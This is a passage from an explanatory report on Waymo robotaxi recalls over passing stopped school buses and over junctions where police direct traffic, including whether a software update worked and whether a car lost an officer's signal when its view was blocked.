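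A quick repair may not work in other cases either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether Waymo's software update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

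The recall over junctions where officers direct traffic by hand followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. The published accounts do not establish whether the car dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer. If it did, the fault would resemble that of the Uber car in Tempe, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

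None of these accounts links either November recall to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but the recalls and the changes involve the same intersections. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this is common in outages and at large events. A car that crosses at dark traffic lights without requesting help has to recognise an officer there and retain the officer's last hand signal when a passing bus blocks its view.
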